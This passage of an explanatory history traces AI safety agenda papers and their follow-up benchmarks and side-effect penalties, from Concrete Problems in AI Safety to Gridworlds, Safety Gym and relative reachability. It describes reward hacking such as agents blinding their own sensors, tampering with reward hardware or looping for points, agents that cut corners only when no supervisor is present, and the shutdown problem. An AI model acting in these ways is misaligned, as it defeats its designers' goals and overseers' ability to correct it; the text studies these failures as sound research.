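# Research-agenda papers without experiments in AI safety: how they were published, reviewed and cited

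## What an agenda paper is and what machine learning reviewers ask for

An agenda paper is a research paper whose main contribution is a set of open problems. It gives reasons for working on each problem and suggests ways to begin, but reports no new experiments. Several of the best-known papers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm, are agenda papers. This is a little odd because AI safety overlaps heavily with machine learning, which is largely experimental. Machine learning researchers publish mainly through three yearly conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Reviewers at these conferences usually look for measurements.

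*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the model for the genre. It describes five ways in which a machine learning system could cause an accident and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, or switch off its own vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. For each problem, Amodei, Olah and colleagues reviewed earlier work, sketched possible remedies and proposed experiments, but they ran none of these experiments. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) has a more regular layout, with a "Motivation" passage followed by a "Directions" passage. The "Directions" passages repeatedly use the word "could" to propose research, such as building benchmarks of extreme events or studying attacks that a human observer would notice.

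### Surveys, position papers and theory papers

A survey organises and assesses existing work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), for example, covers RLHF, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Surveys also raise open questions, but in the closing discussion. An agenda paper is mostly about open questions, and it discusses earlier work mainly to show what remains to be done.

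A position paper argues for one view about what the field should do. The view is often in the title, as with *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), which advises reviewers not to demand large experiments when a paper's main contribution is conceptual. In its call for position papers, NeurIPS asks for a central claim that a reader could sum up in less than three sentences, and it excludes literature reviews. ICML's review form for position papers includes a question about whether the title states the position. A title that names only a topic, such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", does not. That paper contains opinions, but they are spread over five problems, and the only thesis that covers them all is that the problems deserve work.

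A theory paper may also contain no experiments, but it has proofs. Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), one of the sample theory papers that NeurIPS (2026) lists for authors, proves that a model needs far more parameters to pass smoothly between its data points than to merely fit them. A reader can check a proof line by line, but can't check most of an agenda paper as definitely.

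These types overlap. The organisers describe one of the sample position papers on the same list, on Bayesian deep learning, as "close to a review paper". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the RLHF paper that later sections follow, is both survey and agenda. Casper, Davies and colleagues wrote that they "survey" the technique's problems, and a page later that they want to identify open questions for further research. They also proposed standards for what companies should disclose, which is more typical of a position paper. The 2016 paper is a mixture too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) treats it as a survey and taxonomy of 170 earlier papers. Amodei and colleagues explained that they reviewed prior work at length where a sizable literature existed, as on safe exploration, and were "more exploratory" on side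 effects and reward hacking (a system scoring well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend). All of these are agenda papers because they give the reader a list of things to do.

### What a main-track reviewer has to judge

In its general guidelines for 2026, NeurIPS asks reviewers for its main track, the stream for ordinary research papers, to judge four things.

- **Quality:** whether the work is technically sound, whether evidence supports the claims, whether the methods are appropriate, and whether the paper is a complete piece of work or still in progress. Reviewers also consider how honestly the authors assess their own weaknesses.
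- **Clarity:** whether the paper is well written and well organised. A superbly written one would let an expert reproduce its results.
- **Significance:** whether other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them, and whether the paper advances understanding in a demonstrable way.
- **Originality:** whether the work brings new insight and differs clearly from what came before. A new method is not necessary.

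ICML's main-track criteria for 2026 are nearly the same, with "soundness" and "presentation" in place of quality and clarity. (NeurIPS authors now also declare a contribution type, which changes how reviewers apply the criteria.)

An agenda paper can do well on originality, where the questions explicitly include novel "problem framings", and on significance, if it prompts other people to do research. It is weaker on quality. Amodei and colleagues called some of their own suggestions preliminary and not "fully fleshed out", and a strict reviewer could fairly call that work in progress.

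NeurIPS and ICML both ask whether claims are well supported "e.g., by theoretical analysis or experimental results", so theory can suffice without experiments, and the "e.g." leaves room for other kinds of support. ICLR's reviewer guide counts drawing attention to a new problem among the legitimate aims of a paper, and says that a lack of record-breaking results is not by itself grounds for rejection. But ICML's scale for the overall score is written for papers that include an evaluation. The top grade calls for "strong evaluation", a weak accept may have "limited evaluation", and "weak evaluation" is one of the listed reasons to reject. Reviewers have to guess how to score a paper with no evaluation. All of this wording is from 2026 and doesn't show what instructions reviewers had in 2016.

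The most detailed evidence on what earned papers credit in practice is now rather old. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every quality presented as a merit. They started from seven ethical principles and user rights in earlier literature and added other values as they found them. Pairs of annotators covered 40% of the papers and agreed 87% of the time, though their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.45).

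Performance appeared as a merit in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. The novelty was mostly technical, and very few authors justified their work with a new philosophical argument or a new synthesis, which are much of what an agenda paper offers.

This finding is about what authors wrote in influential papers from those four years. Birhane and colleagues reasonably infer from it what authors think reviewers value, since authors write to win reviewers over. But the sample contains only papers that reviewers accepted and many people then cited, so it cannot show whether reviewers were rejecting papers without numbers or whether hardly anybody was submitting them.

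More recent evidence comes from ICLR, which publishes reviews even for rejected papers. For *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) sampled 4,000 papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences. They used a language model to label the strengths and weaknesses in each review, then fitted a regression to find which labels went with which scores. Complaints about novelty and contribution had the largest average coefficient (0.47), followed by complaints about experiments and evaluation (0.32). The most common concerns about experiments and evaluation included weak or insufficient baselines (existing methods to compare a new one against), too few datasets, and missing ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes).

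Those coefficients are not very reliable. The regression scored 0.49 with all the labels, on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and 0.43 with word counts alone. What reviewers complained about is more useful here than the exact weight of each complaint, because a missing baseline or ablation is a fault only in a paper that proposes or tests a method.

### Claims about methods and claims about problems

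Side effects are the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because its objective leaves that damage out. A paper on side effects might contain both a claim about a method, such as "Our penalty reduces side effects", and a claim about a problem, such as "Side effects are an unsolved problem".

The simplest penalty that Amodei and colleagues considered charges the agent for changing the world. Let *s*₀ be the initial state of the environment, *s*ᵢ the present state, and *d* some measure of the distance between two states. With a weight λ that sets the price of change, the agent maximises something like

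task reward − λ · *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed a simple test for penalties in general, a toy world in which the agent has to move a block among vases. The layout changes randomly every episode so that the agent cannot just learn one course. If the penalised agent breaks two vases per episode, that number alone doesn't show whether the penalty reduced the damage. Experimenters also need to run the same agent without the penalty on the same layouts, and preferably test a rival penalty as well, so a reviewer is right to ask for a baseline here. They also need to report how often the block arrives, since an agent that stands still breaks no vases but never completes the task.

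The claim that side effects are an unsolved problem requires showing that the problem exists and that it is unsolved. To show that it exists, authors can point to a real accident, build a demonstration, or argue from how objectives work. Amodei and colleagues argued that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else, so an agent optimizing it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain in the task.

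To show that the problem is unsolved, authors have to explain why each known remedy falls short. The distance penalty fails because the agent would resist every change to its surroundings, including changes that people make. One fix is to compare the actual outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. Another idea is to penalise *empowerment*, which measures in bits how much control an agent's possible actions give it over its future state. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. Readers can check these objections without running an experiment.

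This second argument needs no baseline, because there is no new method to compare with one. Experiments could still help, for example by running every known penalty in the vase world and recording how each one fails, but they would be testing the existing methods. Failures would make the claim more credible, but no number of them could prove it, and a single penalty that worked in every case would refute it.

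The Conference on Learning Theory's *Call for Open Problems* (2026) invites submissions of up to four pages that state an unsolved problem clearly, explain why it matters, and describe prior work and any partial results or barriers. It asks authors to consider first whether a paper solving the problem would be a clear accept. This test works well for mathematics, where people can generally agree on what a solution would be. There is no such agreement for "avoid negative side effects", so an agenda paper has to define what would count as a solution or leave it vague. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a good penalty for side effects should transfer successfully to totally new applications, which describes what to improve more than how much improvement would be enough.

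Claims about problems need support, even though they don't need baselines. ICLR gives its reviewers an example of a good review that recommends rejection partly because the paper never shows that its problem exists. The reviewer wanted an experiment to distinguish the supposed problem from a familiar one. Three kinds of claim in agenda papers are open to the same objection.

The most obvious is the prediction that a failure will occur or become more common. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. They had examples from several domains, including an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead picked up radio emissions from a nearby PC. These examples show that reward hacking happens, but establishing a trend would take measurements on agents of increasing complexity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*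 checks the definitions instead, comparing three of the five problems with real-world cases to see what the definitions leave out.

Claims about which problems to prioritise are harder to support. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that priorities are often unclear, and then named four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Some of their strongest evidence comes from a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. This is a reason to start soon, but it does not show that these four areas deserve effort ahead of a fifth. Showing that would require some comparison of the harm at stake and the progress that a year's work might bring in each area.

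Some claims are about what can be fixed. Casper and colleagues labelled each problem with RLHF either "tractable" or "fundamental", calling a problem fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They labelled people's inability to judge difficult work fundamental, and cited an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. The experiment is good evidence that people miss errors, but much weaker evidence that no improvement within RLHF could help enough. Casper and colleagues called the distinction "soft" and gave their reasons for each label in an appendix, which is about as much as one can ask without a proof or a long run of failed attempts.

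### How such papers reach readers

The quickest route is to post a preprint on a public server, usually arXiv. Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but do not peer-review them, and in October 2025 arXiv tightened its rule for computer science surveys and position papers. Workshops, typically one-day meetings attached to a conference, offer lighter review, and NeurIPS lets authors submit work from a non-archival workshop to its main track afterwards. Journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) review papers all year round. TMLR does not test for novelty or significance, and NeurIPS is giving 64 TMLR papers a place at its 2026 conference. Some conferences, such as ICML, run a separate track for papers that argue a view, with different criteria from the main track.

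## 2014 to 2016: Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out by the quickest of these routes, as a preprint, in June 2016, and Google and OpenAI announced it on their websites. Two other groups had already published agendas for making AI safer, one seeking new mathematics and the other broad support for the whole subject. Neither agenda gave machine learning researchers much to test.

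### Two earlier agendas

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) laid out the research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of very advanced AI. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build a system much smarter than people that would reliably pursue the goals its makers intended. Four of their six topics were about reasoning in general: how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should evaluate actions it won't take, how confident it should be in logical claims it has no time to prove, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. The other two were how to build an agent that lets people correct it and how an agent could learn what people value.

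Each topic has at least one short entry headed "Technical problem", and some have toy versions. The "shutdown problem" is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it any reason to cause or prevent the press. This is hard because an agent has a reason to guard the button if it expects to score less once it is off, and a reason to press the button itself if it expects to score more.

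Soares and Fallenstein argued that theory should come before practice, using chess as their example. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the full tree of possible moves. No computer can search that tree, but without the idea of it, a programmer could hardly justify trusting a shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence needed a similar foundation, and that where mistakes can kill people it is "crucial that the theory come first". A later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, uses the milder phrase "certain theoretical insights". MIRI published the original itself as a technical report, and the agenda later appeared as a book chapter (Soares and Fallenstein, 2017).

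The most detailed record of what machine learning researchers thought of this programme is from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, was considering a grant to MIRI. MIRI submitted five recent papers and results. Two of the funder's four technical advisers read each of the first four, and eight outside academics (seven professors and a graduate student) also wrote reviews. The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing AI risks. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

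Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticism reasonable. But it pointed out that two of the criticised papers had led directly to a stronger result, logical induction, which the outside reviewers had not seen. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without a longer discussion than they had time for.

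Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Outside academics judged MIRI's progress, but Open Philanthropy relied on its advisers to judge whether the agenda was worth pursuing. Those advisers were Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two others. Their doubts about MIRI's agenda help explain why they wrote a different one, but those doubts are hardly an independent comparison of the two. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had put some mainstream AI researchers off AI safety.

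Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, covered far more topics in less depth. They called for research on unemployment, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, as well as on computer science. They grouped the computer science research under four headings: verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security, and control ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

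The difference between verification and validity matters for the work that followed. A proof that a system is safe has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". A system with a correct proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can repeatedly dump out its dirt and clean it up again. Better proofs would not help here, because this behaviour meets the requirement.

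The research agenda by Russell and colleagues grew out of a 2015 conference and was the basis for an open letter that collected over 8,000 signatures. *AI Magazine* printed both, the letter as Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), *Letter to the Editor*. Its listed authors include Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of DeepMind. The reception was much warmer than MIRI's, but signing the letter also required much less of researchers, who could endorse robust AI without changing what they worked on. Some critics still called the agenda "anti-AI", which Russell and colleagues firmly rejected. The agenda suggested very few experiments. One, described in half a sentence, was to study simple systems that acquire resources as a means to other goals.

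### Accidents and where they come from

Amodei and colleagues limited the subject to accidents. They defined an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. This excludes deliberate misuse, as well as privacy, fairness and economic effects, which they listed separately while supporting work on them. The definition sets no minimum level of intelligence, so it covers speech recognisers as well as superintelligences.

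"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by where in the design process things go wrong. In the first category, the objective itself is wrong, so the system does harm even after perfect learning from unlimited data. Side effects and reward hacking belong here. In the second, the objective is right but impractical to evaluate often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. In the third, the objective is right and can be evaluated often enough, but the system makes bad decisions because its training data are too few or badly chosen, or because its model is too simple. This category includes safe exploration and distributional shift.

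"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates all five problems with an office-cleaning robot. The robot should clean without breaking vases (side effects) or disabling its vision to avoid seeing mess (reward hacking). It has to tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone without asking about every object (oversight). It should try different ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket (exploration). It should also recognize that the harsh chemicals it learned to use on a factory floor might be wrong for an office (distributional shift).

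### A penalty on impact, worked through

Amodei and colleagues gave no numbers for their impact penalty, but an invented example shows how it works and how it fails. Suppose a robot earns 20 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point for every step. The straight route takes 4 steps and breaks a vase, for a score of 16. Walking around the vase takes 7 steps and breaks nothing, for a score of 13. Without the penalty, the robot takes the straight route and breaks the vase.

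We now subtract the penalty given earlier, λ · *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), where λ is the weight given to change. For simplicity, we apply it once, at the end, and define *d* as the number of objects that differ from their starting state. The box has moved on either route, and on the straight route the vase has changed too.

| | No penalty | λ = 5 | λ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 16 | 6 | −14 |
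| Round the vase | 13 | 8 | −2 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 5 the robot goes round. At λ = 15 it does nothing, because moving the box is also a change, and the penalty for it now exceeds the reward for the job. Any λ between 3 and 13 gives the right behaviour here, but a designer who doesn't know in advance what the robot might break can't work out that range.

Next, a colleague walks in and puts a cup of coffee on a table. The robot didn't cause this change, but it still counts against the robot, whose best score at λ = 5 drops from 8 to 3. If the robot could keep the cup out by spending two extra steps blocking the doorway, it would score 6. Amodei and colleagues predicted this resistance to other people's changes.

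The fix is to measure the distance from the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing, instead of from the starting state *s*₀. The cup would have arrived anyway, so the robot no longer loses points for it and scores 8 again. Blocking the door now counts as a change, so a robot that does this scores 1.

Because "doing nothing" is hard to define, Amodei and colleagues suggested starting instead from a policy known to be safe but inefficient, and improving on it. The designer still has to choose the distance measure *d*. If *d* counts the objects that changed, nudging a chair is as bad as breaking a vase, so the robot would break one vase to avoid nudging two chairs. The paper's example is a spinning fan, which counts as always changing or not changing at all, depending on how the designer represents it.

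*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also suggested ways to avoid writing *d* by hand. A system could learn the penalty from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Or a designer could penalise the robot for merely being in a position to do damage, for instance by bringing a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. But a naive version of this second penalty could encourage the robot to destroy a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

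"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a toy world with a block to move and vases as obstacles. Because the world contains no other people, it would show whether a robot breaks vases but not whether it keeps its colleagues out of the room.

### The other four problems

Amodei and colleagues listed six ways reward hacking can happen. One is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if its designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Another is that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, so an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with that hardware.

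"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests trip wires as one defence. The designers deliberately leave a weakness that a well-behaved agent would not exploit, monitor it, and stop any agent that does exploit it. Amodei and colleagues conceded that a capable agent might recognise the trap and do something less obvious instead. They also proposed an experiment based on the "delusion box", a device from earlier theoretical work that lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be doing well. They wanted environments in which delusion boxes arise naturally, such as a physics simulation detailed enough for an agent to alter the light around it. The aim would be to find agents that do the real task anyway.

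Scalable oversight is the problem of training an agent when good feedback is scarce. The ideal reward for an office-cleaning robot might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody will do that for every training example. Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error but sees its reward on only a small share of episodes. It is still evaluated on all of them, so it has to find signs of success that are easier to observe and learn when to trust them.

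The proposed experiment starts with a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes. It tests whether the agent can learn nearly as fast as it would if the reward were visible in every episode. The next step is Atari games, in which the agent could learn to read the score off the screen. This proposal is the most conventional of the five, and it includes a baseline, an ordinary algorithm that learns only from the episodes with visible rewards. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" adds that a good method would be useful even apart from safety.

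Safe exploration is a problem because an agent that learns by trial and error may try something harmful. In an Atari game the worst outcome is a lost life, but a robot helicopter can crash. Engineers can program the helicopter to climb whenever it gets too low, which works when they know everything that could go wrong. A more general approach is to let the agent experiment freely only where it can recover from any mistake, such as high in the air. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a benchmark made up of toy environments with different kinds of trap, each with enough of a pattern that a careful agent could predict the danger. A single agent design would have to avoid disaster in all of them. Other researchers soon built such benchmarks.

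Distributional shift means that a system meets data unlike the data it trained on. Amodei and colleagues wanted such a system to often do well on the new data and to detect when it is doing badly. One existing method, importance weighting, gives each training example *x* the weight *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), where *p*₀ is the distribution in training and *p*\* the distribution in use. Suppose that noisy recordings are 5% of a speech system's training data but 50% of what it hears in use. Each noisy example then counts ten times and each clean one about half. If only one training recording in a thousand were noisy, each noisy one would count 500 times, and the result would depend heavily on a few recordings. The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Testing this assumption requires labelled data from the new setting, which is unavailable.

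"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment: training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and testing it on noisy and accented speech. The recogniser would have to be well calibrated, even if it transcribed this speech poorly, so that it was right about 70% of the time when it was 70% confident.

### Why it read as machine learning

MIRI's agenda already contained the problem of side effects, under the name "Domesticity". Soares and Fallenstein asked how to give an agent an incentive to have a low impact, and illustrated the difficulty by asking how to tell it not to affect the physical world when its own memory is physical. The corresponding heading in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is "Define an Impact Regularizer". A regularizer is a term that machine learning researchers commonly add to an objective to discourage solutions they don't want, so readers familiar with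 regularizers can see roughly what code to write.

Both agendas also use the example of a circuit that an evolutionary algorithm turned into a radio. Soares and Fallenstein concluded from it that testing is not enough and that designers need a formal understanding of why a system will behave as intended. Amodei and colleagues treated it as one of many known cases of reward hacking. Most earlier work on reward hacking had been theoretical, so they called for experiments that could induce the problem and test solutions.

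The fullest account of the paper's aims is an interview with Amodei in Conn's *Transcript* (2016). Amodei had worked on speech recognition and had seen systems do very well on clean recordings of American speakers but terribly on accents or noise. He found a fair amount of research on such failures, but it was scattered among largely unrelated papers, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about machines smarter than people. He found their work thought-provoking, but thought it important to stick for now to the kinds of system that people were building. The paper was meant for the "middle space" between these two literatures.

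This explains the paper's long reviews of earlier work and its tone. Amodei and colleagues wrote that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a useful discussion of accidents and could make it needlessly speculative, and they cited two critics of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), was blunter and called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". They kept the long-term concern, though. Amodei told his interviewer that Bostrom's scenarios are roughly what the same five problems would look like in a system more powerful than people. A year later, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) summarised his view that researchers could work on safety in the same way as on any other part of machine learning.

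Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote the paper with John Schulman of OpenAI, Steinhardt of Stanford and Christiano of Berkeley. It is hard to know how much of the paper's success came from its wording and how much from these affiliations. MIRI's second agenda, on machine learning, could have provided a useful comparison. MIRI announced it in May 2016, a month before the paper appeared, and it covered eight research areas, including how to design systems that avoid large side effects (Taylor 2016). But Open Philanthropy did not review that agenda thoroughly because MIRI had done very little work on it yet.

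### Publication and reception

Google's research site lists Amodei and colleagues' paper only as a preprint. Neither Olah's announcement nor Amodei's interview mentions a submission, and no record of peer review has turned up. The authors may never have submitted it, but a rejection could also have left no public record, because NeurIPS and ICML did not publish their reviews of rejected papers in 2016.

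The paper did have readers before its release. The acknowledgements thank twenty people for discussions and another nine for detailed feedback, including Legg, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Few conference papers get readers of that standing, but the authors chose them, and none of them could reject the paper. Some slips also remained. For example, the abstract calls one of the five problems "scalable supervision", while the section on it is headed "Scalable Oversight".

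The first public responses were friendly, and many came from people close to the paper. Krakovna (2016), who had given feedback on the draft, called it a "milestone" in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*. Holden Karnofsky (2016), Open Philanthropy's executive director, recommended it as an example of the research his organisation most wanted to fund, and disclosed that four of the authors were friends and advisers. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Brockman were more modest, acknowledging that many of the problems were "not new".

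Amodei reported that the press and AI researchers had also been very positive. His best example was Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic about long-term risks from AI, who told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Etzioni's praise counts for more than praise from friends, though he did not oppose safety research in general. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld had published a call for safe autonomous agents, which all three agendas cite.

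Amodei thought that sceptics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, because they could not see how anyone would work on long-term risk. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described the problems so that a researcher could "sit down and write a paper". Amodei called it "more kind of an agenda paper" and said he and his colleagues meant to follow it with work on real systems. He gave "the promise of real empirical work" as one reason for the excitement. If he was right, these readers still wanted experiments, and accepted a paper without any because they expected the experiments to come next.

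## 2017 to 2020: The five problems become benchmarks and draw criticism

Readers of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were waiting for experiments, which began to appear in 2017. The first large set came from DeepMind, whose researchers had not helped write the 2016 paper.

### Two scores for every game

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced nine small games, each on a board of at most ten squares by ten. The agent moves one square at a time. By default it loses a point per step, and in several games it earns 50 points for reaching a goal. Every game has two scores. The agent learns from its reward but never sees the performance function, which measures what the designers really wanted.

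The games cover eight problems. In four of them, which Leike and colleagues called specification problems, the two scores differ because the reward leaves out something the designers care about. In the other four, which they called robustness problems, the scores are identical and the difficulty is to keep earning reward when conditions are hard. Side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift all have a game, but scalable oversight does not.

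In the side-effects game, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the game, lists a reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35 for the short route, and 43 on both for the long route. An agent that learns only from reward will therefore take the short route and leave the box stuck.

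Two games test for reward hacking. In one, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can earn as much by moving back and forth over one tile as by racing round the track. In the other, the agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for each one that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, a miniature version of the delusion box that makes every tomato look watered.

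Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each game. Both learned to earn plenty of visible reward but did badly on the hidden score in the box, boat and tomato games. In another game, where taking a shortcut loses 30 points only if a supervisor is present, they took it when the supervisor was absent. In the distributional-shift game, a bridge over lava moves by one square after training. The agents then averaged −72.5 and −78.5, sometimes running straight at the lava. In the safe-exploration game, both learned to cross an island, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

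Leike and colleagues acknowledged that the failures on the specification problems were nearly inevitable, because neither algorithm can guess a score it can't see. They argued that the test was still fair because real designers also write rewards that leave things out, and an agent should follow the spirit of its objective.

The more useful contribution was a way to compare remedies. A reader who agreed in 2016 that side effects were a problem might not know whether a proposed penalty helped, but after 2017 could run the penalty and see whether the agent scored 35 or 43. However, each hidden score applies to a single game, and Leike and colleagues warned that an agent designed using the hidden score would not count as progress.

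### Safety Gym

OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) moved tests of safe exploration from gridworlds to simulated robots. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei built it, and Amodei had also co-written the list of five problems. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the robots, called Point, Car and Doggo, which have to steer to a goal without entering unsafe areas.

Safety Gym also has two numbers, but the agent sees both of them during training. One is the reward for the task and the other is a cost for each safety violation. The agent's problem is to

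maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ *d*,

where *d* is a limit that the designer sets. Ordinary agents earned high rewards by ignoring the costs. Agents that put a price on violations, and raised it whenever the average cost went over the limit, were much safer but earned less. They also kept to the limit more reliably than constrained policy optimization, a more elaborate method that Achiam himself had helped to invent. This is the kind of result that an agenda paper cannot provide, since nobody could have got it from argument alone.

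Safety Gym also has vases, and it rearranges its layouts every episode, much as Amodei and colleagues had proposed for their vase world. But the designer already penalizes touching vases, so Safety Gym tests something easier than the original side-effects problem, in which the hard part was for the agent to work out that vases matter.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues published *Safety-Gymnasium*, a successor to the Safety Gym benchmark, in 2023. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls the successor standardized and widely used.

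### Relative reachability

The side-effects problem led more directly to new methods than any other problem on the 2016 list. Amodei and colleagues had suggested fixing their impact penalty by comparing the world with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing, and the new methods started from that idea.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that this fix can lead a robot to undo what it was rewarded for doing, which they called offsetting. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a change for as long as it stays intact. The robot's best plan may be to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

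A later version of the paper adopted a remedy from Turner's work, which is to make a new comparison at each step. This compares the robot with one that acted identically up to that step but then did nothing on it. The robot is penalized only once for each change, when it makes it, so it has no reason to undo the rescue.

That settles what to compare the world with, but the designer still needs a measure of distance. Krakovna and colleagues used the number of situations that the agent can still bring about. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *s*ₜ is the present state, *s*′ₜ the comparison state and *S* the set of all states, then

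*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0),

where the sum runs over every state *s* in *S*. This is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't offset losses. As an invented example, take a world with 100 states in which the agent could reach all of them by doing nothing. If pushing the box sideways puts 2 states permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.02. If pushing it into the corner puts 60 out of reach, the penalty is 0.6. A simpler measure, which asks only whether the agent can restore the comparison state exactly, can't tell the two pushes apart. Neither push is exactly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box.

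Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of comparison state and distance measure with a simple learning agent. In the box game, whatever the comparison state, relative reachability scored close to the maximum and the simpler measure scored zero. With the starting state as the comparison, relative reachability led the agent to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. With the step-by-step comparison, relative reachability passed the tests in the box, sushi and vase games.

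Krakovna and colleagues used the hidden score, which the agent never saw, to set the weight of each penalty. They tried eight values for each penalty on each game and kept the one that scored highest. This is a fair way to show that some weight works, but the designer of a real robot has no hidden score to consult. They acknowledged other limits themselves. The exact measure compares every pair of states, which is not feasible in anything much bigger than a gridworld. Doing nothing is also a poor standard of comparison for a car on a winding road. If the car did nothing, it would crash and spill the coffee anyway, so it gets no penalty for spilling it.

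### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their agent has its real task and also a set of auxiliary goals, which it never pursues. For each auxiliary goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect for that goal after taking action *a* in state *s*. Writing ∅ for doing nothing,

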